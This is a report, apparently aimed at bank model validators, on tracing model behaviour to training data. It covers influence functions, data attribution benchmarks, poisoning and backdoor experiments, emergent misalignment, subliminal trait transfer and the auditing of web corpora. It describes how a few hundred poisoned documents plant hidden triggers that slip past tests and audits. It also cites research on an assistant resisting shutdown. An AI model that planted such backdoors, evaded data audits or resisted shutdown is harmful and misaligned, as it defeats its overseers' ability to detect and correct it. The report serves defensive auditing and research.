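Influence functions are a shortcut that statisticians developed in the 1970s. Instead of removing an example, the analyst calculates what would happen if it counted very slightly less in training. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, write the influence of a training example *z* on an output *z*′ as

*I*(*z*, *z*′) = ∇*L*(*z*′)ᵀ · *H*⁻¹ · ∇*L*(*z*)

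where *L* is the training penalty. ∇*L* is its gradient, a list of slopes that show how the penalty would change if each parameter moved a little. The formula is easiest to read from right to left:

- ∇*L*(*z*) is the push that the training example gives to each parameter.
- *H* is a matrix of curvatures, which measure how sharply the average penalty bends as the parameters move. Its inverse, *H*⁻¹, converts the push into a movement, which is large where the penalty is nearly flat and small where it bends sharply.
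- ∇*L*(*z*′) converts that movement into a change in the penalty on the output.

Dividing by the number of training examples gives the estimated rise in the penalty on *z*′ if the developer removed *z*. A positive result means *z* made the output more likely.

Suppose a lender's model has one parameter, θ, which is the loss it predicts for every loan, and the penalty is half the squared error. Ten old loans lost 5 on average (in thousands), so θ is 5. One of the ten lost 14, and a new loan loses 3. The slope of the penalty is 5 − 3 = 2 for the new loan and 5 − 14 = −9 for the old one, and the curvature is 1. The influence is 2 × 1 × (−9) = −18, or −1.8 after dividing by ten, so removing the old loan should reduce the penalty on the new one by 1.8. The actual reduction is 1.5, because the other nine loans lost 4 on average and the penalty falls from 2 to 0.5. The estimate would be closer if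 the old loan were one of 10,000.

For a model with a billion parameters, *H* has a billion times a billion entries, so nobody can invert it. Researchers use approximations instead. The crudest ignores curvature. Another, called EK-FAC, handles each layer of the network separately and breaks that layer's curvature into smaller pieces.

The formula has two stated assumptions of its own, that training reached a true minimum of the penalty and that the penalty curves upwards in every direction from there. Sindlinger and colleagues note that neural networks usually violate both. A validator could challenge the method on these grounds before seeing any results.

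*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to use the method on large language models, with up to 52 billion parameters. One of the responses studied was an AI assistant's refusal to consent to being shut down. For an 810-million-parameter model, the most influential training passages shared words with the refusal, such as "continue" and "existing", but had little to do with its meaning. For the largest model, the most influential passage came from a story in which a lonely computer pleads with its crew to stay, and the next was about a man struggling to survive in a desert.

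These passages are suggestive, but the researchers didn't show that they caused the behaviour. Influence was spread over many passages. The researchers searched only a fraction of the corpus, and they analysed pretrained models although the assistant had also been fine-tuned. They didn't retrain any model without the passages. They checked their approximation against a related quantity that is easier to compute, but left open how well that quantity captures the effects of training.

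### The linear datamodeling score

Researchers usually check attribution scores with the linear datamodeling score. They remove random groups of training examples, retrain the model without each group, and compare the actual changes in its output with the changes the scores predicted.

Suppose four training examples, A, B, C and D, have estimated effects of 0.30, 0.10, −0.05 and 0.20. Each figure is the predicted rise in the penalty on one output if that example is removed from the training data. The predicted rise from removing a group is the sum of its members' figures.

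| Examples removed | Predicted rise | Actual rise after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| B and D | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| A and C | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| C and D | 0.15 | 0.10 |

The score is the correlation between the two rankings. The method put the first and last subsets in the right places but swapped the middle two, which gives 1 − 6 × (0 + 1 + 1 + 0) / (4 × 15) = 0.8. A perfect ranking would score 1, and guessing would average 0.

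Four subsets are far too few in practice, since a random ranking would score 0.8 or more one time in six. The score also doesn't depend on the size of the predictions. If every prediction in the table were ten times larger, the score would still be 0.8, but the predictions would be useless for working out how much a memo would change.

### Near-exact attribution

In *MAGIC* (2025), Ilyas and Engstrom avoid approximating the curvature. Their method works back from the finished model to the first training step, adding up the effect of each example's weight at every step. This gives the exact slope of the output with respect to that weight, even if training has not reached a minimum. They also fix the seed and the data order, so the result applies to one particular model, like the one a bank has.

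MAGIC was tested on Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, by removing a random 1% of the fine-tuning data at a time. Its linear datamodeling score was 0.97, while EK-FAC and another established method did no better than guessing. On a small image classifier, MAGIC scored 0.96 and the older methods about 0.25. The older methods are designed to predict the average over many seeds, which is easier than predicting one particular model. The result is still a reason for caution about the passages that EK-FAC found for the 52-billion-parameter model.

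Scores this accurate come close to giving the validator a way to calculate how a change in the data would change a memo, which was missing for the line about forum text. But they are straight-line estimates that get less accurate as more data is removed, and the researchers saw a decline by the time they had removed 20%. Cutting forum text from 38% to 28% of a corpus means removing about 14% of the corpus, so the estimate for that change would probably be less reliable than the 0.97 suggests.

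For each output, the method also takes three to five times as much computation as the original training. That is practical for fine-tuning a small model, but not for pretraining a large one. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) tried to share the computation among many outputs. They fine-tuned a language model with 92 million parameters on 2,048 short passages and studied 500 outputs. With a separate backward pass for each output, the score was above 0.99. When they used fewer passes, their best method scored 0.55 with 100 passes and 0.39 with 50.

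### Tests on larger language models

Most researchers can't afford to retrain a large model hundreds of times, so newer benchmarks plant examples in the training data and test whether attribution methods find them. In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) mixed fewer than 100 unsafe conversations into 10,000 harmless ones and fine-tuned models with up to 8 billion parameters. No attribution method performed best on every test.

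The hardest version of the test also included safe refusals of harmful requests, which look much like unsafe conversations. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the score of the best gradient-based method fell from 0.63 to 0.44 or lower, on a scale where 1 means every unsafe example ranks above every safe one. WildGuard, a separate model that reads and classifies each conversation, scored 0.82, almost the same as before. Attribution was still of some use, because retraining without the 30 examples that one method ranked highest made the models safer.

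Tracing is harder when many documents state the same fact. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, so they knew exactly which documents the model had learned each fact from. When one document stated a fact, a method called TRAK found that document about 90% of the time. When 50 documents stated it in different words, TRAK found fewer than 10% of them, and EK-FAC's success rate fell from 70% to 45%. An ordinary keyword search did well throughout, partly because the invented facts contained distinctive names.

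Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to two design choices. Most methods average over a whole document, although only a few tokens may state the fact. The usual penalty also has almost no slope for a token the model already predicts with 99% confidence, so the tokens it has learned best barely count. Changing the penalty and counting only the highest-scoring tokens raised the success rate by 35 to 72 percentage points. Such a large gain from two simple changes suggests that the poor results aren't a fixed limit. Conclusions from older attribution studies may also have depended on unexamined choices.

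Sindlinger and colleagues studied pretraining instead of fine-tuning. They trained small models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences that supported certain facts, and picked facts that only the model trained with those sentences had learned. For a fact such as Paris being the capital of France, they expected the influential sentences to mention both places. At most 35% of the ten highest-scoring sentences did. That is far better than chance in a search of 5 million sentences, but many of the others mentioned only one place. Some of these may have helped, because a model that has often read about Paris is more likely to guess it. A validator who looked only at the top ten couldn't tell a helpful sentence from a mistake by the method.

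Developers can't always tell from high influence scores what to remove, either. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) notes recent findings that influence estimates can correspond only weakly to the effects of deleting or reweighting data. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) discusses a 2025 experiment by Coalson and colleagues on toxic output. Dropping the 10% of documents with the most influence on toxicity reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Dropping half of the documents reduced it by 33%, but made the model clearly worse at predicting ordinary text. The document scores had mixed toxic passages with common function words and odd tokens in harmless text. When the researchers instead targeted individual tokens during training, toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its former level.

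### Matching text instead of tracing causes

OLMoTrace uses a much simpler method, searching the complete training data of the OLMo models, about 4.6 trillion tokens, for word-for-word matches with an answer. The corpus is sorted in advance, like the index of a book, so a search takes about 4.5 seconds. The program finds the longest matching stretches, keeps those with the rarest words, and shows up to ten documents for each. In one example from Liu and colleagues, a user clicks on a claim about Seattle's Space Needle and finds web pages with the same wording.

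A match proves that the words were in the training data, but not that the model wrote them because of that document. Liu and colleagues warn users against reading matches as causes. The phrase "strong and stable cash flow" might appear in 50,000 documents, and the model would probably still write it if any one of them were missing. It might even write it if all of them were missing, by combining words it had learned elsewhere.

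A document can also influence an output without sharing any phrase with it, as the desert story may have done. Small changes in wording are enough to hide a source from exact matching. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that OLMoTrace did much worse than a rival method on code passages of more than 15 tokens whose variables had been renamed.

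A validator can answer some questions by checking whether a particular text is in the training data. If the memo tool quotes a lending rule that the regulator has repealed, a match with an old web page shows where the wording could have come from, and she can check whether the corpus also has the new rule. This method may not work when the tool describes weak companies too favourably, because there may be no phrase to search for.

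### Investigating a known failure

Attribution is most practical for a dataset that the bank chose itself. Suppose the bank fine-tuned the memo tool on 5,000 old memos. The team calculates how much each one influenced the favourable memo about the bad accounts. Among the 50 with the highest scores, the validator finds 35 in which loan officers had ignored inconsistent figures.

The scores could be wrong, so she shouldn't rely on them alone. The team can remove the 35 memos, retrain, and repeat the failed test. It should also retrain with 35 random memos removed, to check whether retraining alone changes the answer. If the failure disappears only when the original 35 are removed, and does so with several seeds, she has good evidence that those memos are a cause. If it persists in both cases, the cause may be in the pretraining corpus, which the bank probably can't search. The influence calculation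 also requires both the model's parameters and the data, and a bank that rents a model from another company may have neither.

The validator also has to supply the formula with an output, *z*′. She could write a bad memo herself, without waiting for the model to produce one, and calculate which training examples make it more likely. But she must already have thought of that kind of failure. She can't use influence scores to find out which memos to worry about, whereas she could use the volatility assumption to foresee what could go wrong with an option price.

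### Could attribution become a standard audit tool?

Some researchers expect attribution to become part of how people hold AI systems to account. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) connect it to governance and accountability, but still call it a fundamental open problem. Software for running attribution on large language models is also becoming available, such as the library *dattri-LLM* (2026). *Concept Influence* (2026) defines influence on a behaviour, not only on a single answer, which would suit a validator worried about flattery in general.

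Matlin and colleagues offer a better answer to the problem of unknown failures. They argue that attribution should ultimately identify properties of data that people can test elsewhere, rather than rank documents for one model. If several investigations found that training on memos with unexplained figures leads a model to overlook bad accounts, a validator could look for such memos in the next dataset before anyone trained on it. Attribution would then gradually supply the links between data and behaviour that datasheets lack.

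This is plausible, but Matlin and colleagues report no new experiments. They say they would be proved wrong if selection rules derived from attribution did no better on new corpora than cheaper rules at the same total cost. Results from WildGuard and keyword search show that cheap alternatives can be hard to outperform.

An audit also has to give the same answer whoever carries it out. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose the method that supports the claim they want, even if other methods give negative results. A developer accused of training on unsuitable data would have a reason to do this. An attribution audit would need a written policy like the one the EBA wants for tests of representativeness, but there is no agreement yet on which method the policy should specify.

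## How can a very small part of the training data change behaviour?

A validator who can't trace every failure to its source might still decide in advance which data to read most carefully. Starting with the largest items, as she would in a financial review, works badly for training data because some behaviours depend very little on the share of the data that produced them.

### Why reviewers start with the largest items

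Suppose a bank has a loan book of $1 billion, and its 300 largest loans account for $950 million. An auditor who checks those 300 and finds no errors knows that the bank has not overstated the book by more than $50 million, because it can't overstate a loan by more than the amount it recorded. If an error of $50 million wouldn't change anyone's decision about the bank, she can skip the smaller loans. Auditors call this limit on acceptable error a materiality threshold.

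By the same reasoning, a reviewer might read every source that makes up at least 1% of a corpus and skip the rest. This is sensible if she cares only about average loss. In the earlier mixture-law example, moving one percentage point of the corpus from forum posts to business documents would change the loss by only about 0.006.

A bank's validator cares about particular behaviours, though, and a document's effect on those has no limit comparable to the recorded amount of a loan. A document that makes up a millionth of the corpus can have far more than a millionth of the effect on what the model does in a given situation.

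### 250 poisoned documents

A poisoned document is a training document that someone has planted to make a model misbehave under a chosen condition, such as when the prompt contains a particular phrase. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker would control a fixed share of the corpus, for example 0.1%. In a corpus of 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. On this assumption, larger corpora are safer because an attacker has to plant more text in them.

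Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by pretraining 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each corpus. They trained all four model sizes on about 20 tokens per parameter, and the two smallest also on half and twice that amount, to separate the effect of corpus size from that of model size. They ran each combination with three random seeds.

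The poisoned documents trained the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, which is a harmless behaviour. The researchers measured success by the rise in perplexity, a score for how unpredictable a text is. A rise of more than 50 meant the text had visibly broken down. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but 100 documents didn't work. Without the phrase, the models wrote normally.

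The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training data for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for a 13-billion-parameter one. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them from the documents' effect.

A few poisoned documents can change how a model responds to a trigger phrase because the rest of the corpus presumably doesn't contain that phrase, so the model learns nothing from it about what should follow. Every document that contains the phrase would therefore be poisoned, however large the corpus is. Souly and colleagues also note that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution of the poisoned documents.

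They found the same pattern in fine-tuning when they trained Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion parameters, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the attack's success, which depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. Without the trigger, the model still refused, and it did about as well on standard tests as a model trained on clean data. A validator who ran only those tests would have no reason to suspect the attack.

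The results have several limits. Gibberish is easy to teach, and a more complicated behaviour might need more documents. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading models. In related tests, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect, at a rate that depended on how the poisoned examples had been mixed in. The researchers also didn't check whether a behaviour planted in pretraining survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant. They stress that they have not demonstrated a complete attack on a realistic system.

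### Flawed code and broad misbehaviour

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues reported that language models fine-tuned on a narrow set of code examples with security flaws behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code. This effect is harder to anticipate than that of a poisoned document, which contains the behaviour it teaches.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a control experiment in which Betley and colleagues presented the same flawed code as material for a security course and fine-tuned on that instead. The broad misbehaviour largely disappeared. The two datasets were nearly identical token by token, but in the control dataset the person asking for insecure code had a good reason. A reviewer who counted the security flaws would have given both datasets the same score.

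One explanation is that the model already has an internal pattern for a badly behaved character, and the flawed examples strengthen it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* tested this with steering, as in the 4chan experiment. Ordinary fine-tuning on bad data produced broad misbehaviour in 27.7% of answers. Removing the pattern from the model's internal values throughout fine-tuning reduced this to zero, and adding it to a model that had never been fine-tuned raised misbehaviour to as much as 45.4%. These percentages depend heavily on the test questions, so they don't show how often such a model would misbehave in a bank.

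The same work found that spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more subjects made the broad misbehaviour worse. A materiality threshold applied to each subject separately can miss data spread in this way. Suppose a fine-tuning set has six categories of 10,000 examples each, and the reviewer investigates any category in which more than 3% of the examples are bad. If 600 bad examples are all in one category, she finds 6% there and investigates. If there are 100 in each category, she finds 1% in each and investigates none, although the second dataset may do more harm.

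Others have reproduced the basic effect across model families, sizes and fine-tuning methods, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), but researchers still dispute why such narrow data has such broad effects. The misbehaviour also varies from question to question. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal values from before the narrow fine-tuning to partly predict which questions it would answer badly afterwards. If so, some of the information a validator needs is in the original model, not in the dataset she is reviewing.

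### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues found an effect that reading the data wouldn't reveal. They gave a language model, the "teacher", a system prompt (a standing instruction that comes before the conversation) telling it to love a particular animal. The teacher then continued sequences of three-digit numbers, and the researchers discarded any output that contained anything else. They fine-tuned a "student", a copy of the same model without the instruction, on the remaining numbers. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named the teacher's animal far more often than it had before fine-tuning.

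How can numbers carry a liking for cats? Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer the following account:

1. The system prompt shifts the teacher's internal values in a fairly constant direction.
2. That shift makes the teacher mention cats when animals come up, and it also slightly changes which numbers the teacher writes.
3. The filter removes anything about cats but leaves the changes in the numbers.
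4. The student learns to imitate the numbers, and the easiest way to do so is to shift its own internal values in the same direction.
5. The shift then has its other effect, and the student prefers cats.

To check the first steps of this account, the researchers blocked the shift while the teacher wrote its numbers, leaving the system prompt in place. Students trained on those numbers hardly picked up the preference. When the researchers created the shift directly, without a system prompt, the student acquired the preference. For four animals, the shift didn't change the original model's stated favourite, and students never acquired a preference for any of them. The account is incomplete, because undoing the shift in a trained student removed only a little over half of the preference.

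Even most of the numbers may be irrelevant to the effect. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* traced it to a small set of "divergence tokens", the rare positions where teachers with different preferences would write different numbers. Leaving those positions out of training removed most of the effect.

A student can also pick up traits other than a favourite animal. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher that had learned to count letters in words answered a set of unrelated instructions, and a student trained on those answers got better at counting letters. When the student was a different model, it scored 9.5%, about the same as a control's 9.3%. The paper also reports that a backdoor, a behaviour with a hidden trigger like the one in the poisoning experiments, can pass from teacher to student.

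### Is subliminal learning an artefact of one training method?

Most of these experiments used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute than full fine-tuning. LoRA keeps the model's original parameters unchanged and trains a small addition to them. For a table of 4,000 by 4,000 parameters, full fine-tuning adjusts all 16 million numbers. LoRA at rank 8 trains two smaller tables, one of 4,000 by 8 and the other of 8 by 4,000, and adds their product to the original. Together they contain 64,000 numbers. A higher rank means more numbers to train.

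In June 2026, Nief, Fu and colleagues argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that subliminal learning comes from LoRA. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on number sequences at different LoRA ranks and measured how often its answers mentioned the teacher model's favourite animal.

| Rank | Cat | Wolf | Eagle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.5% | 8.9% | 4.7% |
| 2 | 10.7% | 1.0% | 16.6% |
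| 8 | 39.0% | 20.8% | 22.8% |
| 32 | 12.3% | 50.4% | 21.1% |
| 128 | 1.4% | 37.1% | 71.9% |
| 512 | 1.8% | 10.3% | 6.5% |

Each preference was strongest at an intermediate rank, which varied by animal. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning. Blank and colleagues also found no effect with full fine-tuning in three models.

The effect also depended on the system prompt. When Nief and colleagues trained the student at rank 32 with a prompt that called it ChatGPT, it mentioned wolves in 96% of answers under that prompt but in fewer than 1% under Qwen's default prompt. They concluded that subliminal learning is too fragile to be a stable way of passing on behaviour. The bank may never create the conditions for the effect, but a validator who tests with the wrong prompt could miss a strong one.

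The claim about LoRA now looks too strong. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports the effect under full fine-tuning in a model with 160 million parameters. That model is tiny, but the earlier negative results also came from limited tests. Nief and colleagues trained on 10,000 sequences with a single learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Full fine-tuning seems to need a suitable rate and much more data. With up to a million sequences, the same Qwen model picks up preferences under full fine-tuning.

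Tang and colleagues also asked whether the teacher and student have to share a model. When they shared one, 97% of the students in the main set of experiments showed a stronger preference than any student in the control group, and those students typically gained 35 percentage points. When the two models had different starting parameters and were trained on their data in a different order, 19% of students exceeded every control student, and they typically gained 0.8 points. The effect can cross between models, but it is usually weak when it does. The strongest cross-model results often came from training the student for so long that it got worse at ordinary language.

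The effect is real but depends on the conditions, and a bank could easily meet those that most favour it. A team that lacks examples might ask a general-purpose model to write 10,000 practice memos, then use LoRA to fine-tune the same model on them. If the model wrote the memos under a system prompt to please loan officers, the fine-tuned model might pick up some of that tendency, even if the memos look perfectly sound. This is a guess, because the detailed experiments were mostly about animals and nobody seems to have tested attitudes to lending.

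### What should count as material?

With a materiality threshold of 1%, a reviewer of the 260-billion-token corpus would ignore any source smaller than 2.6 billion tokens. The 250 poisoned documents total about 420,000 tokens, roughly 6,000 times less than that. Lowering the threshold to 420,000 tokens doesn't help much, because the corpus contains about 620,000 portions of that size. An attacker could also spread the documents over many sources so that each source's share fell below the threshold. A random sample would probably miss the documents too, because they make up so little of the corpus.

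The share of the relevant data might be a better measure. If a model has seen 300 documents about a certain kind of guarantee and one company wrote 250 of them, that company's documents are material to what the model writes about those guarantees, even if they are a tiny part of the whole corpus. But the reviewer has to choose a subject before she can calculate this share, which she can do for a guarantee that the bank uses every day but not for a trigger phrase she has never heard of.

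A reviewer who read every line would find the poisoned documents, because they contain visibly odd text. She would also see the flaws in the code, but might not expect them to affect conversations about other things. She would find nothing wrong with the number sequences. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* also concludes that standard auditing of the input data would not catch the signal.

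A computer may be able to detect a signal that a reader can't. Tang and colleagues replaced a teacher's numbers with random ones, keeping how often each number appeared but removing any pattern in their order. In their smallest models, students still acquired between 40% and 92% of the preference, so the counts carried much of the signal. In larger models from another family, the figure was only 5% to 36%. A reviewer with a clean set of numbers from the same model could notice that the counts differed, but she couldn't tell from them that the difference indicated a preference for elephants.

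*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a more direct method, which recovers the teacher's trait by searching for a prompt that would explain the data. This kind of review needs a language model as well as the dataset. Developers can also remove a trait, but according to *Measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices*, an effective early method works only if they already know which trait to remove.

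Provenance records could be more useful here than the data themselves. The most informative fact about the number sequences is that a model with a particular system prompt wrote them, and a good record would include it. Even that might not be enough, because Tang and colleagues found that teacher models with similar preferences passed them on to different degrees, depending on how the teachers' own training documents had expressed the preference. A reviewer might therefore also need records for the teacher's training data, and for the training data of any model that wrote it.

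On-policy distillation leaves even less to inspect. The student writes its own text, and the teacher supplies only the probabilities it would have given to each next token, which the student learns to match. Tang and colleagues screened out text about animals and still found that preferences passed to the student, mostly through the probabilities for animal words that never appeared in the text. A few hundred different texts, each used many times, had about 90% of the effect of 20,000. A datasheet that described only the text would omit the probabilities that changed the student's behaviour.

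### Are these effects rare outside experiments?

A validator could reasonably reply that researchers looked for these effects and chose conditions that would produce them. Banks don't review every theoretical risk, and a threshold that works for nearly all models might be good enough. Research on subliminal learning partly supports this reply. *Measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices* calls the effect "very brittle", since changing any one of many variables can remove it. A bank that trains its model on outputs from another company's model is probably at less risk than one that uses the same model to generate the outputs and to learn from them.

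Some of these conditions are common, however. Developers often train models on other models' outputs, and commercial fine-tuning services commonly use LoRA. Cloud and colleagues found their strongest and most consistent results with OpenAI's models, which they trained through the company's own service. OpenAI doesn't disclose the training method that service uses. A shared model also isn't always necessary when the data are richer than numbers. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that traits can pass between different models when the questions behind the data cover a broad range of subjects, as a bank's would.

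Rarity is a weaker defence against poisoning, because an attacker chooses the conditions. A bank wouldn't estimate its fraud risk from how often random clerical errors look like fraud. Attackers also seem to have the opportunity. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter enough of Wikipedia to affect 0.27% of a widely used training corpus, which is more than 1,000 times the share that the 250 documents made up. The experiments can't show whether anyone has a motive to do this to a tool that drafts credit memos.

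A team can cause emergent misalignment without an attacker, through the ordinary mistake of fine-tuning a model on examples with a serious flaw that nobody noticed. But real datasets usually mix good and bad examples, so the effect may be weaker than in experiments where nearly every example is bad.

We don't know how often these effects occur in models that people use, and a lack of reported cases is poor evidence that they are rare. If a trigger phrase appears in one prompt in a million, a validator who tests 10,000 ordinary prompts has about a 1% chance of encountering it. If she finds nothing, she still has almost no evidence about whether the trigger exists, although she has learned a good deal about the model's usual behaviour.

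## Why is a web-scale pretraining corpus so hard to review?

Because testing can miss a rare behaviour, a validator might instead search the pretraining corpus for its cause. Most of a large corpus comes from the web, usually through Common Crawl, a public archive that has saved more than 250 billion web pages over 18 years. Nobody can read that much text, and the usual shortcuts for reviewing it work badly for finding something rare.

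### Reading

Suppose a developer trains a general-purpose model on 10 billion documents containing 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words. One person reading 250 words a minute without a pause would need 750 million hours, or about 86,000 years, to read them all. A team of 10,000 people reading full time would need about 42 years.

Some corpora that anyone can download are now larger than this. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) gives the size of C4, an early one. *Dolma* (2024) and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describe two from the Allen Institute for AI, and *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) describes the largest, from the company Essential AI. The reading times are rough, partly because projects count tokens differently.

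| Corpus | Tokens | Time for one person to read it |
|---|---|---|
| C4 (2019) | 156 billion | 900 years |
| Dolma (2024) | 3 trillion | 17,000 years |
| Dolma 3 Mix, for Olmo 3 (2025) | 6 trillion | 34,000 years |
| Essential-Web (2025) | 24 trillion | 137,000 years |

A datasheet is much quicker to read than the corpus, and *Dolma* includes one. On the question of unsuitable tasks, *Dolma* answers that the corpus is a poor substitute for the original sources for people who want to read them, and refers users to the licence for restrictions. A validator can't tell from this answer whether a model trained on Dolma should draft credit memos.

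### Sampling

Random samples are good for measuring common things. If a reviewer finds no spam in a random sample of 3,000 documents, she can be 95% confident that spam makes up less than 0.1% of the corpus. But in a corpus of 10 billion documents, nearly 10 million could still be spam.

Now suppose she is looking for 250 poisoned documents, the number that was enough to plant a behaviour in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. If she draws *n* documents at random, the chance that she misses all 250 is

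(1 − 250 / 10,000,000,000)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*n* / 40,000,000)

To bring this down to 5%, she has to draw 40 million × ln(20), or about 120 million documents. At an average of 1,500 tokens each, reading them would take one person about 1,000 years. Her sample would probably include only a few of the 250, and she would still have to recognise them.

She can do better if she has some idea where to look. If all 250 were on one website with 10 million pages, a sample of 120,000 pages from that site would be enough, and a small team could read those in a year or two. But an attacker has no reason to keep them in one place.

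### Automatic screening

A computer can check every document. Suppose a filter catches all 250 poisoned documents and wrongly flags only 0.1% of clean ones, which would be very good for a text classifier. It would still raise 10 million false alarms, so only about one flagged document in 40,000 would be poisoned. At a minute per document, one full-time reviewer would need about 93 years to check everything flagged.

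Half of the filter's alarms would be real only if it flagged no more than one clean document in 40 million. To show that a filter was this accurate, reviewers would have to run it on about 120 million documents known to be clean and get no false alarms.

A developer can skip the reading and delete everything the filter flags. That removes 0.1% of the corpus, far less than O'Brien and colleagues removed when they filtered out biology text. False alarms are therefore a much bigger problem for a reviewer who wants to know what is in a corpus than for a developer who wants to keep something out. But a developer still has to know what to screen for, and a bank can't delete documents from a model that someone has already trained.

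### Obstacles that have nothing to do with size

Most reviewers can't do these calculations because developers keep their corpora secret. In 2023, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues complained in *What's In My Big Data?* that the developers of GPT-4 and PaLM-2 had disclosed little about the sources, size or contents of their training data. Two years later, *Essential-Web v1.0* described a trend towards even less transparency, including among companies that let anyone download their models.

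Even an open corpus can be hard to explain, because other models often select its documents. DCLM-baseline, a widely used corpus of 3.6 trillion tokens, contains the 10% of documents that a small classifier scored highest. The classifier was trained to recognise text resembling a set of instructions and answers, plus posts from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. If a page about loan covenants is missing, a reviewer can't look up a rule that explains why, because the reason is in the classifier's parameters. The classifier is itself a learned model with few stated assumptions, so a reviewer who turned to the data because she couldn't review a model's assumptions has the same problem with the filter.

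For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues used two language models to remove private information from a collection of PDFs. One checked the first page of each document for personal details, and the other read the first 5,000 characters to classify the document. The researchers gave a bank statement as an example of something to remove. This filtering is sensible for privacy, but it also removes documents that closely resemble what a bank would give the model.

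Models also write some of the text. After the main part of pretraining, Olmo 3 went through "midtraining" on another 100 billion tokens, about 58% of them from sources that the researchers label synthetic. These sources include reasoning traces from Google's Gemini, whose training data is not public. A reviewer can read every trace, but the experiments on subliminal learning suggest that she might also need to know about the model that wrote them.

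The mixture isn't constant either. The Olmo team collected a pool of 9 trillion tokens and trained on a selection of about 6 trillion. The model might see a web page seven times or never, depending on the page's quality score. To set the share of each topic, the team trained many tiny models on different mixtures, fitted formulas to their results, and searched for the mixture with the best predicted scores. Science and software gained a much larger share than they have on the web, but nobody wrote down a reason for the exact figures, because they came from the search. Midtraining and a final stage on long documents used different mixtures again. The order can matter. Tice and colleagues found that a relatively small number of good examples at the end of pretraining worked nearly as well as many spread throughout.

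Finally, sources change or disappear. The creators of a text corpus usually keep a copy of the text, but a reviewer may not be able to compare it with the original page. When Dodge and colleagues tried to date the pages in C4, they found that the Internet Archive had indexed only about 65% of them. Image datasets can be worse. LAION-5B, which developers used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion, contains more than five billion links to images, according to 404 Media, but not the images themselves. A reviewer who downloads the images today may not get the ones a developer downloaded in 2022.

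### Audits of text corpora

Despite these difficulties, researchers have audited several corpora and found things that the creators hadn't documented. C4 is a good example because its filters were simple written rules, one of which removed every page that contained a word from a public list of obscene words.

Dodge and colleagues published their audit of C4 two years after the crawl that supplied its text. By then, other researchers had already trained two of the largest English language models of the day on C4. The audit counted the tokens from each website, and the team was surprised to find that Google's patent site was the largest source. More than a tenth of the patents came from offices that require filings in a language other than English, so much of the text in those patents was probably machine-translated.

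By Elazar and colleagues' count, even the patent site supplied well under 1% of C4, so a reviewer who read only the websites above a 1% materiality threshold would read nothing.

To study what the word list had removed, Dodge and colleagues rebuilt the corpus without it and compared the two versions. They sorted 100,000 of the removed documents into groups by vocabulary, and only 31% fell into groups that were largely sexual. Others were about medicine, law or politics. Using a dialect classifier, they estimated that the list had removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6% in White-aligned English. These percentages are approximate because the classifier was trained on tweets. Nobody could have discovered this pattern by reading C4, because it didn't contain the removed documents.

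Elazar and colleagues later examined ten corpora, including C4, with two basic operations, counting and searching. About half of the documents in one corpus, RedPajama, were exact duplicates of others. Another corpus contained an estimated 4 billion phone numbers. They searched for phone numbers with text patterns, then checked 100 matches by hand for each corpus. In a collection of image captions, only 7 of the 100 matches were real phone numbers, so a screening rule can perform very badly on text it wasn't designed for.

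They also plotted the lengths of all the documents and checked for spikes, which didn't require them to know in advance what they might find. Nearly 1% of the documents in The Pile, a corpus from 2020, were exactly 8,194 characters long, because they came from a set of mathematics problems that somebody had cut to that length. Similar spikes in C4 revealed large numbers of template-generated web pages that had been in the corpus for about four years. But a spike appears only when many documents have similar lengths, so 250 documents of ordinary, varied lengths wouldn't produce one.

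### Child abuse images in LAION-5B

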